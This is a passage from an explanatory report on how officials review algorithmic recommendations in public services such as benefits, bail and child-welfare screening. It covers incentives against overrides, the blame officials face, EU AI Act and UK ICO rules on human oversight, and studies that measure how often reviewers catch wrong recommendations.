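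The Home Office may have reasons for giving officials longer to undo a rejection than an acceptance, such as letting staff return to a case when new information arrives. But if the tool wrongly recommends someone for deportation, accepting the recommendation is the dangerous mistake, and officials have less time to undo it. Such errors could realistically happen because, according to Privacy International, immigration records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

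Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025 about IPIC and a second tool, used in the electronic monitoring of migrants. In a statement Privacy International published when it announced the complaint, representatives of affected migrants said that officials sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. These accounts come from opponents of the tool, and they don't show how often officials accept a recommendation that they would reject if both choices took the same effort. Even so, if officials must give reasons only when they reject a recommendation, the record is weakest for acceptances, where an official may have checked nothing.

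Targets for completed claims also discourage rejection. At four minutes a claim, Mrs Hale's reviewer could approve 105 claims in a seven-hour day. Suppose a rejection takes 24 minutes, because he has to read the file, recalculate the income and write his reasons. If he rejects five recommendations, he finishes 80 claims, 25 fewer than a colleague who approves everything. A manager who sees only the number of completed claims will think the colleague is better at the job. Something similar happened in Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme. Staff were formally responsible for validating the automated debt notices, but according to the EDPS, targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many staff processed notices without a proper review.

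In the Polish job centres, which used their profiling tool from 2014 to 2019, some managers also discouraged rejection directly. The tool scored a questionnaire and assigned one of three profiles, which determined the help a person could apply for. Niklas reports that the question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers, and that two of the three profiles covered 98% of the unemployed. So few categories probably fit many people poorly. Advisers had the authority to correct the results, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, too little training, and no clear guidance on when or how to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

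An adviser's correction mattered more because unemployed people had few other remedies. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling excluded many people from employment programmes and denied them a right of appeal. When a manager prohibited overrides, a person with the wrong profile could therefore lose the last practical way to correct it.

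### Who takes the blame

The EDPS also observes that officials may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. An official who rejects a good recommendation has made the mistake alone, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can point to the system and the people who bought it. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, gives the example of a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal over low bail for a person who later committed a lethal crime. Part of the criticism was that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

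A simple calculation shows how strongly this can influence a reviewer. Let *q* be the probability, in the reviewer's own judgement, that a recommendation is wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation brings blame *a*, rejecting a correct one brings blame *r*, and any rejection takes extra work *w*. A reviewer who wanted only to avoid trouble would reject when

*q·a* > (1 − *q*)·*r* + *w*, or equivalently when *q* > (*r* + *w*)/(*a* + *r*)

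A reviewer who cares only about avoiding blame and extra work will reject a recommendation whenever he thinks it is more likely wrong than right, if mistaken rejections and mistaken acceptances bring equal blame and rejecting takes no extra work. If a mistaken rejection brings four times as much blame as a mistaken acceptance, he has to be more than 80% sure the recommendation is wrong. If he also dislikes the extra work as much as half the blame for a mistaken acceptance, the threshold rises to 90%. Most officials also care about the claimant, so they would probably reject sooner than this. But an office could still end up with almost no rejections, even if it never forbids them and no reviewer trusts the system too much.

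Accepting a recommendation doesn't always protect the official, though. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, and the media coverage of them, and named a pattern in who took the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains in its summary of a talk by Elish that in a *moral crumple zone* the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system. This can happen by accident or by intention. Mrs Hale's reviewer, whose name was on the refusal, was in this position.

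A person in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, American investigators found that her distraction had impaired her ability to act in time, and that Uber's design had not done enough to ensure she was supervising the car. An inquiry that examined only the driver's conduct would have left the design problem in place.

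A public body could apply the same approach to Mrs Hale's case. If her reviewer had had the full file, half an hour and no penalty for rejecting the recommendation, it would be fair to hold him responsible for missing the letter. Because he had only four minutes and a summary, more of the responsibility belongs to the manager who set those conditions. But excusing reviewers from all blame would give them less reason to check carefully even when they could.

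### Does freedom to reject let bias in?

An official who is free to reject a recommendation for good reasons can also reject it out of prejudice. A binding recommendation would at least treat people with the same score the same way. Bail decisions in Kentucky are a good test of this objection because judges there could reject recommendations with almost no effort.

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. During the period Albright studied, March 2011 to June 2013, a checklist gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, based mostly on criminal history. A court employee described the case by phone to a judge, who decided within a few minutes whether the defendant would have to post money to leave jail. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for defendants rated low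 or moderate risk (13 points or fewer) and made no recommendation for those rated high risk. To reject the recommendation, a judge only had to give a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

Across about 131,000 cases, the rate of release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by around 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, from a baseline of 31%. The method of calculating risk had not changed, and judges could already ask for the risk level, so Albright attributes most of the rise to the recommendation itself. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced judges' liability because the legislature would take some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

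The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not done before. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation made release without money bail 30 to 40% more common among defendants close to the high-risk threshold. The data cannot show what the judges were thinking. Some may have learned what the legislature wanted and agreed with it.

Judges still used their freedom a great deal. On Albright's figures, they required money in roughly half the cases where the law recommended against it. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%, whereas it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. (Release differs from release without money bail, since some defendants pay.)

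According to Albright's March 2024 draft of the same paper, the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. White and Black defendants at low or moderate risk had received similar treatment before the law changed. Afterwards, there was a gap of about ten points between them, even though they all had the same recommendation. Across all defendants, the racial gap was 9.3 points. If the recommendation alone had determined bail, there would still have been a gap of 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

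This supports much of the objection, since a disparity grew where judges were free to depart from a uniform recommendation. But most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general, not because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed for each judge's response, the racial difference in the recommendation's effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. This does not prove that no judge discriminated, and it would not have comforted a Black defendant in a county where the judge ignored the recommendation. But a court administrator who looked for prejudice in one rejection at a time would probably have missed the main cause.

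The racial result needs some caution because the April 2025 draft has no section on race. The study also measures disparity, which doesn't show which rejections were mistakes, since nobody can observe whether a person kept in jail would have offended if released. Kentucky's judges are also elected, which may make them more sensitive to public blame than a benefits officer.

Making recommendations binding would remove one source of unequal treatment but preserve any bias in the recommendations. In Kentucky, the 3.3-point gap would have remained whether or not the differences in scores were fair. In the Dutch benefits service, where the risk model gave people without Dutch nationality higher scores, binding scores would have required officials to discriminate unlawfully.

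Officials who are free to reject recommendations may still fail to correct such bias. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. Participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. If an office rewards speed or savings, its reviewers may use their freedom to pursue those goals.

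### Recording rejections without discouraging them

A public body can look for biased rejections without making rejection difficult. Albright found the Kentucky pattern in ordinary court records, which linked each bail decision to the judge, the defendant's race and the information needed to calculate the risk score. The records did not include what judges and court employees had said on the phone. Albright did not need a longer written justification for each rejection to find the disparity, and such justifications might have hidden it by giving a plausible reason in every case.

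Reasons are still useful for other purposes. The EDPS suggests that reviewers may need to explain why they reject an output, and the council could use a reason such as "the summary left out the employer's letter" to decide what to ask its supplier to fix. But the council could also ask for equally short reasons from reviewers who accept. A reviewer who had to name the document that supported Mrs Hale's income figure would have had to open at least one document. If this took half a minute per claim, 1,000 claims would need a little over eight hours of staff time, and the council could reduce that by asking for reasons in only a random sample of acceptances.

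If reviewers' reasons go straight to the manager who sets their targets, the reviewers may learn to avoid rejections, as Polish advisers had reason to do. A separate team could read the reasons instead. It could compare reviewers, including those who reject almost nothing, over several hundred cases, and reopen some of the files before deciding that anyone had made a mistake.

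## What does the law require of human review?

Mrs Hale's council gave its reviewers four minutes and a summary, when it could have given them half an hour and the full file. The law can restrict such choices. In the EU, the AI Act places duties on the supplier of a system and on the public body that uses it, but most of those duties begin only on 2 December 2027. Data protection law already applies in the EU and the UK, but its special rules on automated decisions cover only decisions in which no person plays a meaningful part.

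The Act covers deployers in the EU, and deployers elsewhere only if someone uses the system's output in the EU, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. It therefore does not cover a British council deciding a British rent claim. To see what the Act would change, suppose Mrs Hale's council is in an EU country.

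### Which systems the AI Act covers

The duties on human review apply only to *high-risk* systems. For public bodies, most of these systems fall under the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which lawmakers considered dangerous enough to regulate closely. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview mentions exam scoring, remote biometric identification, and certain systems that control access to essential public services. A system that recommends who gets help with rent would very probably be high-risk.

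The supplier can't avoid the high-risk classification by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in the legal blog Data Protection Report, 2026). The Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change what the system is for.

Under Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III purpose can fall outside the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. This exception does not cover systems that profile people. The council's system gives each claimant a fraud-risk score, which is almost certainly profiling, so the system would remain high-risk.

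But if the supplier sold the summary tool separately, it could argue that the tool only prepares the official's assessment and so falls within the exception. The draft guidelines require a narrow reading of the exception, yet they place CV parsers, which extract information from job applications, within it. Extracting figures from payslips looks similar. The supplier's argument would be weaker if the tool also chose which documents to leave out, because that choice can decide the outcome. If the argument succeeded, the supplier would have to document its reasoning and register the tool, but none of the duties on human review would apply to the software that lost Mrs Hale's letter. On the Commission's draft reading, the supplier would also not have to assess separately whether the tool posed a significant risk.

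### What the supplier must build

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As the European Commission's copy of the article sets out, the provider must enable reviewers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
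- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the provider must decide on them before the system goes on the market.

Some failures would be easy to establish. If the council's software let a reviewer approve a refusal but not enter a different income, it would lack a working override. A failure involving the missing letter would be harder to establish. A reviewer who cannot compare the summary with the documents will struggle to notice that the summary is defective, which is a good argument that the design breaches the first requirement. But Article 14 does not expressly require access to the original record or another way to reach the answer. A supplier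 could claim to have met all five requirements by providing a clear manual, a warning and an override button, even though Mrs Hale's reviewer would still have had no reason to use the override.

The requirement on automation bias raises a similar problem. Statutes rarely name a psychological tendency, and Article 14 singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. But the requirement is only that the provider enable people "to remain aware" of the tendency. On a narrow reading, a sentence on the login screen might be enough. Awareness would not have given Mrs Hale's reviewer more time. The maze experiments described earlier also suggest that people accept wrong answers partly because checking takes effort, and a warning does not reduce that effort.

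A broader reading relies on the general requirement that people can oversee the system *effectively*. On this reading, a supplier whose screen leads most reviewers to approve without looking has failed, even if it gave a warning. This fits the purpose of the article better, since a warning that changes nobody's behaviour prevents no harm. It is also harder to apply, because the supplier controls the screen but the council controls the targets, the deadlines and the consequences of rejecting a recommendation. Relaxed, well-trained reviewers might catch most of the seeded errors in a supplier's test, yet the same design could fail in an office that allows four minutes per review. Article 14 mentions automation bias in a duty on the supplier, although the deployer controls many of its causes.

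### What the public body must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's main duty. A public body must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article doesn't define these terms, so each is open to dispute.

Competence might mean knowledge of the AI system or knowledge of the benefit rules. An official who understood error rates but had never heard of the arrears rule could not have corrected Mrs Hale's income, so competence probably has to cover both. The Act's general duty on training, in Article 4, is weaker. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended it to require only that providers and deployers take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers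 gave the burden on smaller enterprises as one reason for the change. But they left the word "necessary" in Article 26(2), so a council that assigns an incompetent reviewer to a high-risk system may satisfy Article 4 and still breach Article 26.

Reviewers must have permission to override a recommendation, as well as a button for doing so. The managers of Polish job centres who prohibited overrides made the software's correction function useless, even though it remained in place. A deployer that did this with a high-risk system would breach Article 26(2) by assigning reviewers who lacked authority, and the breach would be fairly easy to prove if the manager had put the instruction in writing.

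"Support" would naturally include time and access to files, though the article mentions neither. The next paragraph of the article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources for the purpose of carrying out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The council might argue that this freedom covers its decision to allow four minutes per claim. But if it organises its staff so that they cannot carry out those measures, it is not using the freedom for that purpose.

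Article 26(1) requires deployers to take appropriate measures to use a system in accordance with its instructions, which gives the supplier's instructions legal weight. Suppose the instructions tell reviewers to compare every summary with the source documents, and this takes 15 minutes. If an office allows only four minutes, a regulator can demonstrate the problem by timing the reviews. If the instructions tell reviewers only to "exercise appropriate judgement", the four-minute limit is much less of a problem. A supplier has some reason to prefer the vaguer wording, since a product that needs 15 minutes of checking is harder to sell as a way to save time.

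Article 26 also requires a deployer to stop using a system, and to tell the supplier and the authority that supervises AI products, if the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Five missing letters in a week might be enough to trigger this duty if they pointed to a fault that affected people's rights, but one probably would not. The article makes no exception for a council that no longer has the staff to prepare claims by hand.

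Other parts of the article help people find out what happened. The council must tell claimants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide their claims. It must also keep any system logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Mrs Hale owed four months' rent by the time she reached the tribunal, so the logs would still have existed. If the council kept logs only for the minimum period, they could be gone before a slower appeal was heard.

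To look for bias of the kind that Albright found in Kentucky, an institution needs data on race or similar characteristics, which data protection law restricts. The Omnibus's new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems, including public bodies, process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards such as deletion afterwards. The article expressly does not oblige them to look for bias. According to the preamble, deployers' own actions can cause bias, which suggests that a council could examine its reviewers' rejections as well as the system's scores.

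A public body may also take on the supplier's duties. If it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, it is a provider as well as a deployer. Article 25, in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also makes a deployer a provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A council that told its staff to use a general-purpose chatbot to recommend refusals could therefore become responsible for everything Article 14 requires, including an override and a safe way to stop a system it did not build.

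### When two people must agree

The Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a camera that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second check helps only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Suppose an officer working alone confirms 20% of wrong matches and rejects 10% of correct ones. If two officers judge separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both confirm only 4% of wrong matches (0.2 × 0.2), but 19% of correct matches are lost because at least one officer rejects them (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the second officer simply follows the first, the figures remain 20% and 10%. Article 14(5) does not specify what evidence the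 two must use, so they could both look at the same blurred image and make the same mistake.

The requirement also does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception is large, and it covers fields in which a wrong match could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. The exception must have a basis in law, so a police force could not drop the second check merely because it was short of staff.

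Article 26 still sets separate limits on police who search recorded footage for a suspect. They need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification from objective facts linked to the offence. They also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. This last rule leaves open how much checking is needed before a decision no longer rests "solely" on the match.

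Mrs Hale's claim would not qualify for a two-person check.

### Assessment before use and explanation afterwards

Article 27 requires a public body to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the system. (Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.) The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the body will use the system, for how long and how often;
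- the groups of people likely to be affected, and the specific harms they face;
- how the body will carry out human oversight, according to the supplier's instructions;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including its arrangements for complaints.

The body must then notify the supervising authority of the results, but Article 27 does not require the authority to approve them. It requires the body to describe its oversight but not to show that the oversight works. Mrs Hale's council could complete that part of the assessment by truthfully reporting that a trained official reviews each recommendation in about four minutes. Still, a regulator or a court could later compare the recorded description with what reviewers actually did.

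In similar cases the council could also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the supplier. This would save work, but a supplier knows little about a particular council's targets or backlog. Where the council's data protection impact assessment already covers a point, the council can refer to it or copy the relevant part. EDRi, a digital rights campaign group, welcomes the survival of the rights assessment, which had come under pressure, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), but warns that cross-references could narrow the assessment to data protection risks. That would matter in Mrs Hale's case because the council could protect her payslips perfectly and still refuse her the money for her rent.

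The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out an affected person's right to an explanation after a decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right still applies when a human signs the decision, because the decision need only be based on the system's output.

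However, the council's explanation could have described the decision accurately without revealing that the income figure was wrong. The council could have replied that software summarised the documents and recommended refusal, that an official approved the recommendation, and that the refusal was based on an income of £1,750. A list of the documents used in the summary would have told her more, and she could argue that an explanation without such a list is not "meaningful". Article 86 does not entitle her to a new review.

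The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that its practical effect may be limited because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an equivalent right and because it covers only high-risk systems. But the GDPR's special rules depend on how much a person contributed to the decision, so Article 86 may be most useful where an official took part but relied heavily on the system.

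### How data protection law treats the reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the restriction, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, but also to describe a weak review as meaningful. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system remains high-risk when an organisation adds a reviewer, and the organisation must then equip that reviewer properly.

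The UK has kept the concept but relaxed the restriction. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, summarises the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 on changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act. The ICO describes a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A British council may therefore let a system decide a claim without an official if the claimant can make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. To automate decisions on a disability benefit, a council would need either the claimant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. If it relied on public interest, the decision would also have to be authorised or required by law, or necessary for a contract with the claimant.

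Under the ICO's test, human involvement must be active and not just a token. One of the draft's criteria for a meaningful review is that the reviewer has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The system's designers do not count as reviewers, because they finished their work before the case arose. None of the criteria that Inside Privacy reports is numerical.

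Oddly, someone in Mrs Hale's position gains the right to human intervention if the council concedes that its reviewer contributed nothing meaningful, but has only the ordinary appeal if the council insists that he did. The people who received the worst review therefore have the most to gain from proving it, but they are unlikely to know how long the official spent on their file.

Organisations do seem to misjudge this. Alongside the draft, the ICO published a report on recruitment based partly on voluntary engagement with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said their tools supported human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often no human was meaningfully involved. An organisation's own description of its review is therefore poor evidence of how that review works. Because these employers agreed to talk to the regulator, the finding doesn't establish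 how common the problem is, least of all in public bodies.

The draft also excludes some simple automation. According to Inside Privacy, a system that only applies rules already set by a person, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type, does not make a "decision" in the relevant sense. A council might claim, perhaps correctly, that comparing £1,750 with the £1,600 limit falls under this exclusion, but her refusal also depended on deciding which documents establish her income, which does not. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026.

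### Why most of the duties are still in the future

The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Its preamble explains that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification.

Public bodies may have longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the preamble, the relevant date is when the first unit of a model went on the market. If the supplier sold the claims system to Mrs Hale's council in 2026, it could sell the same unchanged system to a neighbouring council in 2028, and both councils could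 wait until August 2030. If the supplier significantly changed the design after December 2027, perhaps by replacing the language model that writes the summaries, it would have to comply fully then. This could reward suppliers for keeping an old design, including one that gives reviewers no way to open the file.

The right to an explanation (Article 86) is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It may have little practical effect yet, because the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, and any system now in use was on the market before then. Read literally, Article 111 also exempts operators of those systems from the duty to explain. A claimant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 expressly if they had wanted to delay it, but the wording seems to favour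 the council.

Detailed advice on oversight is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), issued for comment before a final version is adopted, cover which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that guidance on how to comply was to follow separately. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists this guidance and a template for the rights assessment among the Commission's plans for 2026. The amended Act requires this guidance to cover Article 26 as well as Article 14, and to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities. It would be a sensible place to explain what "necessary support" means.

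A European technical standard on human oversight exists in draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute DIN, gives a publication date of 7 August 2026 and a public comment period ending on 7 October. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a supplier that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to DIN, the draft standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore clarify what suppliers have to build sooner than it helps a council decide how many reviewers to employ.

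| Duty | Who owes it | Competence, authority and resources named | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | Provider and deployer | Measures to support staff knowledge, with no guaranteed level | Since 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Design for oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Means to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | 2 December 2027* |
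| Two-person check (Article 14(5)) | Provider designs for it, deployer carries it out | Two people with competence, training and authority | 2 December 2027* |
| Assignment of reviewers (Article 26(2)) | Deployer | Competence, training, authority and support, with no amount of time or staff | 2 December 2027* |
| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | A description of oversight measures | 2 December 2027* |
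| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | None for the reviewer | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably later in practice |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Organisation responsible for the decision | Active review by someone trained and qualified (draft ICO guidance), or else safeguards including human intervention | Already in force |

*Up to 2 August 2030 for public authorities' systems that were on the market before December 2027 and have not changed significantly.

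### What a court could enforce without a number

None of the AI Act provisions in the table sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum false rejection rate or a minimum review time. The same articles do set numbers for other requirements. Two people must confirm a biometric match, logs must be kept for six months, and certain police searches must be authorised within 48 hours. For the quality of a review, the Act uses words such as "effectively" and "necessary".

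Courts regularly apply words like these, and a judge could find some breaches without relying on a number. Examples include a council that assigned nobody to oversee the system, an overseer who had no training, a manager who banned overrides, or software that could not record one. A judge could also compare the supplier's instructions with the office's timetable. Mrs Hale's council would have difficulty defending itself if its instructions required reviewers to open the source documents and its logs showed that they almost never did.

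A case is harder to decide when the council has taken every visible step. Suppose it can show training certificates, a written policy allowing rejection, and an override button that reviewers use in 3% of cases. A claimant's lawyer argues that reviewers still miss most wrong recommendations. To prove this, the lawyer needs to know which recommendations were wrong, but Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not expressly require the council to find out. Even if someone had found that reviewers catch 40% of wrong recommendations, the judge would have no legal threshold to compare that figure with. The council could call it a respectable result for difficult files, and the judge might well hesitate to set a threshold of their own.

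It is also unclear how far an individual could use these duties. Nothing in Article 26 makes a benefits decision invalid if the deployer breaches its duties under the article, so the effect of a breach would probably depend on national law. Mrs Hale won her appeal because her income was below the limit, so the tribunal did not need to decide whether anyone had reviewed her claim properly. Her victory would not have obliged the council to change its four-minute target.

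A regulator is better placed to examine the whole office. National authorities will supervise most deployers. Member states must provide penalties that are effective, proportionate and dissuasive, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain documentation kept under the Act, but under the Omnibus they must now request it through the authority that supervises AI products. That authority must respond without undue delay, and the bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask a council directly. EDRi lists this access among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakened or complicated.

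If lawmakers put a badly chosen numerical standard in the statute, offices could meet it without reviewing recommendations well. An office could achieve a perfect detection rate by rejecting every recommendation. A minimum of ten minutes per claim would be simple to enforce, but a reviewer could meet it by leaving the file open without reading it. Requiring only that review remove more errors than it adds would be a weak standard. In the first council's figures, reviewers corrected 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations and overturned 10 correct ones, so they would pass despite missing 30 errors.

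A duty to measure reviewers' performance might be easier to defend than a fixed threshold. The law could require public bodies to test their reviewers with seeded errors, record both the detection rate and the false rejection rate, and include the results in the rights assessment. Different services could then justify different results, because a missed error in a parking permit matters less than one in a rent claim. Testing would take staff time, and a public body could still choose seeded errors that were too easy. But a claimant's lawyer could challenge the results, and a judge could ask the public body why it had considered catching 20 out of 50 errors good enough.

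## How often do reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

A judge deciding whether catching 20 of 50 errors is good enough would probably want to know what share other reviewers catch. Research offers limited help, because many studies of people working with AI measure how often people agree with the system or how accurate the final decisions are, without counting the errors people catch.

These measures can differ widely. The council's reviewers had a detection rate of 40%, but they agreed with the system in 970 of their 1,000 cases, or 97%. If each case has only two possible outcomes, 40 final decisions were wrong (30 errors they missed and 10 they introduced), so their final accuracy was 96%. The supplier could truthfully advertise 96% accuracy, although the system would have been right 95% of the time without review.

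### Experiments that plant wrong advice

The simplest way to measure detection is to give people advice that the researchers know is wrong. The EDPS describes an experiment published in the journal *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with AI-suggested ratings. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were also affected. The radiologists had the original image and knew how to read it, which met two of the conditions for an independent check. The experiment measured accuracy in the cases with wrong suggestions, which is close to a detection rate but not identical, because the ratings form a scale and a radiologist can reject one wrong rating and choose another wrong one.

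Effort affects detection too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer, but this is only a correlation because the experiment did not assign attitudes. The main comparison gives little indication of how high the correction rate would be in an office.

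Some published figures overstate how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the public. The cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. But the 9% is 143 out of the whole public sample of 1,592, which appears to include people who received correct advice. If only a third of the sample had received wrong advice, those 143 would be 27% of the people who could have made this mistake. The cadets did better than the public on this measure, perhaps because of their training or the kind of person who enters a military academy.

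Both groups also rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. That comparison depends on how much of the advice was correct, so it doesn't by itself show that wrongful rejection is the bigger worry. Suppose the council's reviewers miss 60% of wrong recommendations and reject 4% of correct ones. In 1,000 cases with 50 wrong recommendations, they miss 30 errors and wrongly reject 38 correct recommendations. Wrongful rejections are more common even though a reviewer is 15 times as likely to make a mistake when the recommendation is wrong.

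Detection rates can also vary widely within one experiment. In the Australian test of AI-extracted answers, people who saw the matching paragraphs caught about twice as large a share of the wrong answers as people who saw a model's explanation. Anyone who quotes a detection rate therefore needs to say what the reviewers could see.

### What happened when a score went wrong

A public body can't easily plant wrong recommendations in real cases, because people would suffer if staff missed them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced some wrong recommendations.

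The county runs a hotline for reports that a child may be at risk. Call workers decide whether to send an investigator, which the county calls *screening in*. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for most calls, calculated from public records about the family. The score is based on predictions of whether the authorities will place a child outside the home and whether somebody will report the family again. When the placement score is 18 or more, the screen labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker can still screen the case out with a supervisor's approval.

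Some of the database queries behind the score wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they were shown. They left out calls the county had to investigate by law, since workers had no choice about those.

Workers screened in 66% of all cases with the mandatory label. They screened in 57% of the cases where the correct score would not have produced the label, so they rejected 43% of the mistaken labels, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. Because the 66% includes mistaken labels, the rate for correct labels alone must be higher. If one label in five was mistaken, for example, it would be about 68%. Workers could distinguish correct labels from mistaken ones to some extent, but they still sent investigators to most of the families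 with a mistaken label.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a child welfare case for more than half of the underestimated referrals they visited, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the workers had picked out families who needed attention. Among referrals that should have had the mandatory label, workers screened in roughly the same share whatever score they saw.

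Scores that were too high showed no such clear pattern, except at the very top of the scale. These workers therefore seem to have been better at spotting danger the tool missed than at clearing families it wrongly flagged. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges discounted mistakenly harsh recommendations but tended to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. An office's detection rate can depend on the direction of the error, so someone in Mrs Hale's position needs to know the rate for wrong refusals.

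The 43% is also not quite the kind of detection rate that seeded errors would give, because this study counted a score as "wrong" if it differed from what the model would have calculated from correct data. Many of the differences were small, and a child who should have scored 17 may need a visit as much as one who should have scored 18. A child with a correctly calculated score of 20 can also be safe.

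The results also don't show that workers noticed anything wrong with the scores. They may have judged each family from other information, which happened to agree better with the correct score. The family gets the same decision either way, but a worker who doesn't realise that a score is faulty can't report the fault to the county. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had displayed the data behind each score.

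From discussions with county staff, the researchers identified several factors that probably helped workers catch the tool's errors. Workers had information from the call itself, as well as access to the administrative records and time to inspect them. Those records still held the correct information where the tool had read a zero, so workers had much of what they needed for an independent check. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, which gave them practice in interpreting the records. The study could not test how much each factor contributed because it examined past decisions.

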